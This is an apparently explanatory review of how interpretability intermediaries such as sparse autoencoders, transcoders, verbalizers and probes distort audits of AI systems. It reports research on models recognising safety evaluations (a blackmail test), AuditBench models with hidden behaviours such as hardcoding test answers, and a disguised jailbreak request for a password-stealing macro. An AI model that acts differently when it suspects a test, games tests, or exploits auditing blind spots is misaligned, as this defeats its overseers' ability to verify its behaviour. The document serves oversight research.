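# When a second model explains an AI system: how decoders, image generators and language-model explainers distort audits

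## The target, the intermediary and the auditor

Interpretability is the study of what an AI system has learned and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how neural networks learn but not what they learn. The system under examination, the target model, computes with long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore often use a second model, the intermediary, to turn the numbers into something readable, such as a list of concepts, a paragraph of English or a picture. The auditor is the person, or the AI agent acting for a person, who reads the intermediary's output and draws conclusions about the target.

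A safety test at the AI company Anthropic illustrates this arrangement. It checks whether a language model will resort to blackmail when it learns, in a simulated setting, that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a run in which the target, Claude Opus 4.6, did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about suspecting a test. The researchers also passed numbers from inside the target to a second language model trained to describe such numbers in prose. One of its descriptions from the blackmail test contained the words "this is a safety evaluation context".

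An auditor who reads those words has to decide whether the target believed them. If it did, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would act when the engineer is real. No record shows what the target believed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that its true belief is unobservable.

The sentence could also be true in more than one way. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates truths about the input, the hidden state and the model's processing. As a claim about the input, the sentence is correct because the scenario was a safety test, and a careful reader of the transcript might have guessed this. As a claim about the hidden state, it means that the target's internal numbers differ between this scenario and ordinary use. As a claim about processing, it means that the target used that difference in producing its response. An auditor mostly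 wants to know about the processing, but the transcript can confirm only the claim about the input.

### What the target computes, and what can translate it

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its value is one number in such a vector. Early researchers hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time. Some neurons do track one recognisable thing, such as quotation marks, but many respond to several unrelated things.

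The usual explanation is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with single neurons. Researchers call such a direction a feature. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon. Two numbers then store five concepts, but the features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along its neighbour gives about 0.31 instead of 0. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. It works far better in higher dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons is called superposition.

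An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. The encoder turns the input into the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from it. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the input is an activation and the code is a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. The decoder adds up the directions of the few active features to approximate the original activation. The features are numbered but not named, so a person or another model has to work out what each one represents.

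Language-model explainers do that naming, among other jobs. A labeller reads passages of text on which a neuron or feature was strongly active and writes a short description of what the passages share. With a verbalizer, software inserts the target's activation vector directly into the verbalizer's computation, for instance in the slot where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes text about it. The describing model in the blackmail case was a verbalizer. It was one half of a natural language autoencoder, and the other half turns the text back into an activation.

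For systems that classify images, the intermediary is often an image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and can produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it repeatedly. An auditor can use either kind of generator to search for images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, or to create a counterfactual image by altering a photograph until the classifier's decision changes.

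### Omission, confabulation and misreading

Information about the target passes from its activation to the intermediary's output, and then to the auditor's conclusion. Omission occurs when the intermediary does not pass on something in the activation. Some omission is certain because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information by definition.

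An explanation that depends on the target only through an activation cannot reveal more about the target than that activation does, however long and detailed the explanation is. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio (2016) cite in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here $X$ is whatever the auditor wants to know about the target, $Y$ is the activation and $Z$ is the explanation.

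Yet an explanation can easily contain specific claims that nothing in the intermediary's input supports. Such claims are confabulations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate one way this can happen with a question about which country a person named Alice comes from. The answer might come from what the target has stored about Alice. It might equally come from the verbalizer, a language model that has learned facts of its own and needs only to recover the name. Both answers would look the same, and if the two models have learned the same facts, both would be correct.

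Misreading happens at the last link, when the auditor draws a wrong conclusion from accurate output. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had AI agents investigate them with various tools. One behaviour was a tone that grows much more peppy as a conversation goes on. The agents received summaries of test conversations that explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but they mistook it for sycophancy. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The target had learned to cheat on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, so this was a good clue, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

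People also misread explanations. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 participants four kinds of explanation of simple medical risk models. The models were transparent enough for the explanations to be accurate by construction, so any error lay with the reader. The easiest to follow was a plot of how the prediction changes with two measurements, and 85 percent of participants correctly answered a question about what it showed. The researchers also asked about things the explanations left open, such as how important those two measurements were. On these questions, the best result for any of the four kinds was 39 percent. With two of the kinds, participants who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident than those who saw its limits. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, and specialists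 might do better, but the study gives no reason to think that a clear and accurate explanation keeps people from reading too much into it.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they describe the model being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

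People therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it and approving of it, or by showing that it helps them with their work. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight would misstate what the model relied on.

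A test of faithfulness has to be one that the explanation could fail. One such test is to randomise the target's weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an older result that a method explains nothing about the target if its output stays the same after this change. Since one can find a counterexample to almost any method, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

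### The pull of the prior

Every intermediary brings habits from its own training. Its prior is what it tends to output before its input has told it anything. An idealised intermediary would combine the prior with the evidence according to Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{explanation} \mid \text{activation}) \;\propto\; p(\text{activation} \mid \text{explanation}) \times p(\text{explanation})$$

The last factor is the prior, and the factor before it measures how well the activation fits the explanation. The sign $\propto$ means that one computes the product for every candidate explanation and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

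Suppose an intermediary has two possible outputs, "test" and "not a test", and a prior of 0.8 for "test". If the activation fits both equally well, the intermediary outputs "test" 80 percent of the time, matching its prior. If the activation fits "not a test" four times as well, the products of prior and fit are equal (0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4), so the intermediary still outputs "test" half the time. The figure drops to 20 percent only when the activation fits "not a test" 16 times as well.

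The intermediary's tendencies also affect how much an auditor can learn from the word "test". Suppose that a target produces an activation of type A 80 percent of the time and type B otherwise when it takes a scenario for a test, and that the proportions reverse when it does not. An auditor who could read the activation directly would get evidence of 4 to 1 in one direction or the other. The intermediary outputs "test" for 94 percent of type A activations and 50 percent of type B. It therefore outputs "test" 85 percent of the time when the target took the scenario for a test and 59 percent of the time when it did not, so the word gives the auditor evidence of only 1.45 to 1. The output "not a test" gives evidence of 2.8 to 1 in the other direction. (If the intermediary had an even prior, each output would give about 2.1 to 1.) An explanation that goes against the intermediary's tendencies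 deserves more weight than one that agrees with them, but an auditor has to know those tendencies to apply this.

Real intermediaries only approximate the formula. The closest match is a language model trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the ideal end point of such training as

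$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The starting model acts as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizer with such a penalty and rewarded text from which another network could rebuild the activation. The formula fits their verbalizer only approximately, because they also applied a logarithm to the reward, which changes how strongly the evidence counts, and because no actual training run reaches the ideal end point. It applies even more loosely to sparse autoencoders and image generators, as a way of thinking about what their training makes likely.

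### Why use an intermediary at all, and what a probe offers instead

Alain and Bengio print a picture of a lion both as a photograph and as the file's raw code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time to run. Activations are like the raw code. AI agents have a similar difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of tools that read a target's internals was too long and noisy for their agent to use directly, so they added filtering stages. For the sparse autoencoder, one filter was another language model, which discarded sets of features that shared no common theme. Filtering makes the output easier to use, but it adds another step where relevant information can be lost.

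A further reason, which probably matters more in practice, is that auditors often begin without a definite question. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an audit of a new model starts from vague hunches about why it did something odd, and free-form descriptions can suggest hypotheses that nobody had thought to test.

When the auditor has a definite question, a linear probe is the simpler tool. It is a small classifier fitted to activations from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no question, it multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability: $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Alain and Bengio, who introduced probes under that name, compare them to thermometers placed throughout the network. A probe for the blackmail case needs few examples. The one in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)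 was built from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a user's request and once as a test.

A probe gives the auditor one number, and it can add little information that isn't already in the model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can add. They trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from a language model's activations, then trained them on random labels, one for each word in the vocabulary. The random labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

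| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the small network perform about equally well on the real task. But the small network's results on random labels show that it can learn almost any labelling, so its success is poor evidence that the target's activations encode grammar. The linear probe also memorised many of the random labels, so it too can supply answers that don't come from the target, though to a lesser extent. A verbalizer is a full language model, vastly larger than either.

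A probe has little capacity to invent, but it may still measure something other than what its maker intended. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear probes on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell test questions from everyday requests, much as earlier researchers had. She then rewrote everyday requests in a benchmark's rigid format, such as multiple choice. The probe classed 94.5 percent of them as evaluations because it had learned to detect the layout. When she trained a new probe on data in which format did not reveal the answer, the figure fell to 7.2 percent. She tested this probe on unseen prompts from the same four sets it had trained on, so it may have learned other quirks of those sets. She also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections for testing the safety of language models. Neither probe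 classed any of them as an evaluation.

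## What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct

An auditor using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can search its list of active features for anything of interest, whereas a linear probe requires the auditor to choose what to look for in advance. The list accounts for only part of the activation, and researchers can measure how much it leaves out.

### From activation to feature list

Let $x$ be an activation. The encoder first computes a score for each of the SAE's features, which usually outnumber the entries of $x$ many times over:

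$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern that the encoder compares with the activation. The two $b$ terms are learned constants, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The surviving scores are the sparse code. The decoder adds up the feature directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each multiplied by its score:

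$$\text{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \text{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + S(z)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises codes that aren't sparse. Without this penalty, an SAE has so many features that it could copy every activation perfectly without making any of them easier to interpret.

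Early SAEs used a $\sigma$ that only removed negative scores, and a penalty $S$ equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the scores. This penalty grows with the strength of the features as well as their number. If an activation consists of a single feature with strength $a$, and the SAE gives it a score $z$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 comes out at 2.5, and a feature of strength 0.4 disappears from the list.

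Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty term. The value of $k$ is the same for every token, however much the activation contains. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied TopK to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, leaves scores above it unchanged and sets scores below it to zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Its penalty depends only on that number.

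### The part left over

The error vector is $e = x - \text{SAE}(x)$. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \text{SAE}(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction explained (FVE) is 1 minus this number.

Both quantities use squared lengths, which makes the error sound smaller than it is. If an SAE explains 80 percent of the variance, the error has 20 percent of the squared length of the centred activation (the activation minus the mean). Since $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, the error vector is typically about 45 percent as long as the centred activation. Reducing that to 10 percent would require the SAE to explain 99 percent of the variance.

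The auditor's feature list contains nothing about this vector. The auditor can compute it for any token by subtraction, and so measure how much is missing there. But the result is another long row of unnamed numbers, which is what the SAE was supposed to translate.

A bigger SAE leaves a smaller error, but only up to a point. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to the way the error fell. The fit improved substantially when they added a term that does not shrink as the number of features grows. With $k$ active features, that term is

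$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

For $k = 128$ it is about 0.18, so if the formula holds beyond the sizes Gao and colleagues trained, an SAE with 128 active features would leave about 18 percent of the variance unexplained however many features it had in total. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise, that a small set of features cannot capture.

### Why the same things go missing

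In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They used public SAEs for three open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest.

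The first regression predicted the squared length of the error vector from the activation vector. It explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation (R²), depending on the model, layer and SAE. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the length of the activation vector, did much worse except in the first few layers.

The second regression predicted the error vector, including its direction. R² ranged from 15 to 72 percent and was typically about half. Noise unrelated to the input would have been unpredictable, but a missing feature produces error that this regression can predict. Suppose the SAE has no feature for a direction $u$, and none of its other features overlap with $u$. The error then contains everything the activation had along $u$, namely $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which is a linear function of $x$. Engels and colleagues inferred that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions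 of the activation space. They also checked whether the regression had merely picked up shrinkage. If it had, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured value was around 0.5.

They then predicted a larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so when the two SAEs differed greatly in size. The larger SAE made smaller errors, but its largest errors were mostly on the same tokens as the smaller SAE's.

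The part of the error that the regression could not predict behaved differently. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed at roughly the same share of the variance as the SAEs grew, provided that the number of active features stayed fixed. Nearly all the benefit of a larger SAE came from the linearly predictable part. In other layers the nonlinear part shrank somewhat. To account for this, Engels and colleagues proposed that the error is a sum:

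$$e = \text{unlearned features} + \text{dense structure} + \text{errors the SAE introduces}$$

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has three parts. The first comes from features the SAE hasn't learned, and a larger SAE reduces it by learning more of them. The second is the part of the activation that no short list of features can express. The third comes from representing the learned features inaccurately.

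The evidence for this account is suggestive. The researchers trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The researchers also tested their method by adding known amounts of noise to artificial activations. The method recovered the amounts well when they built the activations from an SAE's own features, but failed when they used random directions. A slower, more thorough search for the best code cut the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

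Whatever the right decomposition, the SAE's omissions are systematic. If it has no feature for a concept, that concept will be missing from its feature lists for all of a hundred prompts on the same subject. An auditor could expect the concept to appear in some of those lists only if the SAE dropped features at random. A larger SAE from the same family may well fail on the same tokens, so it is a poor check on the first. The repeated absence of a feature for deception, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the target model does not represent deception.

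### Putting the reconstruction back into the target

The size of the error doesn't show how much the missing part matters to the target. Squared error weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, and the target may hardly use that variation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Changing activations along that direction after the first token barely affected the target's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations used two features for it.

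A more direct test is to run the target, replace $x$ with $\text{SAE}(x)$ at one layer, and let the remaining layers continue from there. Researchers then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual summary is called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

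The ablated loss is the target model's loss when researchers remove the activation, typically by setting it to zero. For one SAE, the interpretability website Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a loss of 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the SAE in place and 12.44 with the activation ablated. The score is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or 0.99.

That score is high mainly because the comparison is easy to beat. A loss of 12.44 is about what the model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary equal probability. If the SAE did three times as much damage, raising the loss to 3.27, it would still score 0.97. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how much computing power it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss by the usual measure, but with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 performed like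 a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power.

An SAE can also score well by activating so many features on each token that no auditor could read them all for a whole transcript. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss-recovered scores from 0.98 to 0.997 for SAEs with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 features active on each token.

### Are the errors unusually harmful?

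In 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's next-token predictions significantly more than replacing the activations with random points at the same distance from the originals. The result raised the possibility that SAEs lose the information the target model relies on most.

The result depends on what counts as a random error. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a purely random direction doesn't reflect this pattern. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024) that the model was much less sensitive to purely random directions than to random directions with the statistics of real activations.

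However, their own comparison had a flaw. They moved each activation towards another point, which also subtracted some of the original activation, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by moving each activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching statistics. They confirmed Gurnee's original measurement, but the SAE errors no longer looked exceptional against the new baseline. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the baseline had nearly the same effect. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect "disappears", which is a little too strong, since Lee and Heimersheim found considerable unexplained differences between layers. They also tested only GPT-2 small.

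The correction is less reassuring for auditors than it may seem. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of genuine features. An SAE error with the same effect as such a difference therefore affects the target about as much as meaningful content of the same size. Similarly, in the larger of their two Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction restored the target's performance roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

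### Error nodes in circuit tracing

An SAE describes the target's state at one point. To study how one state leads to another, researchers often use a related network called a transcoder. As *Gemma Scope 2* explains, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP (a block within each layer that transforms each token's vector separately) and learns to predict the block's output through a sparse code. Its features therefore approximate a step of the target's computation.

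In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They used these transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. They replaced all the small model's MLPs with its largest transcoder and tested the result on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. It chose the same next token as the original on half of them.

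To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. The patched version's output matches the target's exactly, but only because of these corrections. The researchers draw the computation as a graph, with arrows showing how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so an auditor who traces a decision back to one can go no further.

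Ameisen and colleagues score a graph in two ways. Completeness measures the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from errors. The replacement score measures the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. The replacement score is lower because an error at any step makes a path untraceable. If errors supply 20 percent of the input at each step, only 64 percent of the influence can be traced back through two steps. In one representative graph for the small model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost as high at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

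Pruning a graph to make it readable removes still more. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Error nodes can also dominate part of a graph. One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro to steal passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They attribute this to how different the prompt was from ordinary text. Auditors have particular reason to examine such prompts, and a low average error does not guarantee a low error on them.

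Error nodes also miss some discrepancies. On a prompt about capital cities, the single-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into its first layer. If the target does build up the concept gradually, the simpler graph is wrong about how it does so. An error node would not show this mistake, because error nodes record only differences in the MLP outputs, not in how the target reached them.

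### The best figures of 2025 and 2026

The figures below come from different kinds of intermediary. The transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs, while the SAE reconstructs the running total passed from layer to layer. The last row is from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026).

| Source | Target | Intermediary | Active features per token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
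| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | Transcoder, 10 million features | 88 | 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder, 30 million features | 235 | 21.7% |
| Delisle and Tan | Qwen-2.5-7B | TopK SAE | 64 | 0.04% |

The Qwen figure looks as though it settles the matter, but Delisle and Tan report it as a warning. Many language models produce a few enormous values, known as massive activations, which can be largely independent of what the text is about. In the Qwen model they cause about 99.9 percent of the variance to lie along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets almost full marks before it has captured anything else. If the direction's share of the variance is $w$, and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, then

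$$\text{FVU outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{total FVU}}{1 - w}$$

For Qwen, this multiplies the error by about 890. The SAE explains 99.96 percent of the total variance but leaves 33 percent of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 percent.

Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested. Public SAEs have the problem to varying degrees. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported total. In some other collections, rescaling the activations makes the gap much smaller.

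Training an SAE on a narrower subject also improves reconstruction. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on a single domain consistently explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than the general-purpose SAEs in the original Gemma Scope. What an SAE leaves out therefore depends partly on the text its makers chose to train it on.

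## Which features a sparse autoencoder can find

Even an SAE that rebuilt every activation perfectly could mislead an auditor, because many different sets of features can add up to the same activations. The set an SAE learns depends on its design, its random starting values and its training text.

### What the design assumes

An SAE's design assumes that concepts are directions, that few of them are active at once, and that its dictionary (its complete, fixed-size set of features) is large enough to include them. Real concepts can violate any of these assumptions.

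In early ReLU SAEs and in JumpReLU SAEs, a feature is active when the activation lies on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the target's activations have a value of 3 along some direction for strong suspicion, 1 for weak suspicion and 0 for no suspicion. A feature with a threshold of 2 picks out strong suspicion, but no such feature can pick out only weak suspicion, because no single boundary separates 1 from both 0 and 3.

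In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 only if a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on clusters that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on clusters that no straight line could separate.

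A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active features for each input. This makes the features' boundaries more flexible, but fixing $k$ also limits what the SAE can capture. In a test with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. Hindupur and colleagues built an alternative that passed both tests, but it assumes that distance separates concepts. They saw similar patterns in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and in a vision model. How often the assumptions fail in large language models is an open question.

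Language models can represent some concepts as curved shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. Since feature scores cannot be negative, an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point on a circle centred at the origin. These directions need not correspond to particular days, and rotating them all by the same angle gives another set that works equally well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as capturing a shape through a group of features whose span contains it. An auditor who reads the features one at a time may miss the circle.

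Sparse autoencoders also have trouble separating concepts that always occur together, because one merged feature reconstructs the activations just as well as two and is sparser. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no training objective that only rewards reconstruction can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary affects how finely an SAE divides concepts. Where a small SAE has one feature for mathematics, a larger one may have separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". An auditor can handle this split by reading both features.

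No SAE size gives the "right" division into features, however. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed something. But when the researchers trained another SAE on a large SAE's feature directions, many of those features broke down into combinations of other features. Earlier work with this technique split an "Einstein" feature into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

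Absorption is a more serious problem than splitting. Let $s$ be the target's direction for "starts with S" and $t$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else, the activation is $s$ on the word "sun" and $s + t$ on "short". Two different dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

| Feature directions | Scores on "sun" | Scores on "short" | Sum on "short" |
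|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $t$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses one feature on "short" instead of two, and its scores have a smaller sum, so either kind of sparsity penalty favours it. The encoder can easily produce these scores by comparing the activation with $s - t$, which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". The "short" feature has absorbed the general one, which is now inactive on "short" even though the word starts with S.

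Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept occurs only in the presence of another. They also found absorption in a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 features. Feature 6510 tracks words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead.

The model can still identify the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues prompted it for that letter, setting feature 1085 to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer far more than zeroing any other feature. After they took out the part of feature 1085 that lay along a linear probe's "starts with S" direction, zeroing the feature had no significant effect.

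An auditor who finds feature 6510 inactive and concludes that the target has not registered the S would therefore be wrong. The reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake, because a feature with a different label carries the information. The label on feature 6510 would not reveal it either, since "starts with S" is correct for the strongly activating texts that labellers mostly read. If a deception feature behaved the same way, it could be inactive on a common type of lie that had its own feature.

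Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted, because they included only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over. However, they measured absorption only for first letters, where the hierarchy is unusually strict. Newer designs try to accommodate hierarchies, but in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested current designs on images and found that absorption, both all-or-nothing and gradual, still spoiled the hierarchies.

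### Different seeds, different features

A seed sets the random numbers that an SAE's weights start from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a partner in another, and counted the feature as shared if its encoder pattern and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

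For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 percent of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE were in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words. The overlap was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and it shrank as the number of features grew.

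A later study suggests that the disagreement matters less than these figures imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, though most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The 75 percent is not directly comparable with the 42 percent for Pythia, because the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder directions had to match. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were often trivial, with 39 percent of their labels mentioning substrings, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

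The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs apparently divided that region up differently each time, as they could with the circle of weekdays. Gerasimov and colleagues then built new SAEs from features that recurred across seeds, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. An auditor with enough computing power could do the same, or at least check whether an important feature reappears under another seed. More training data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs need much more data to find reproducible features than to perform well on the usual measures.

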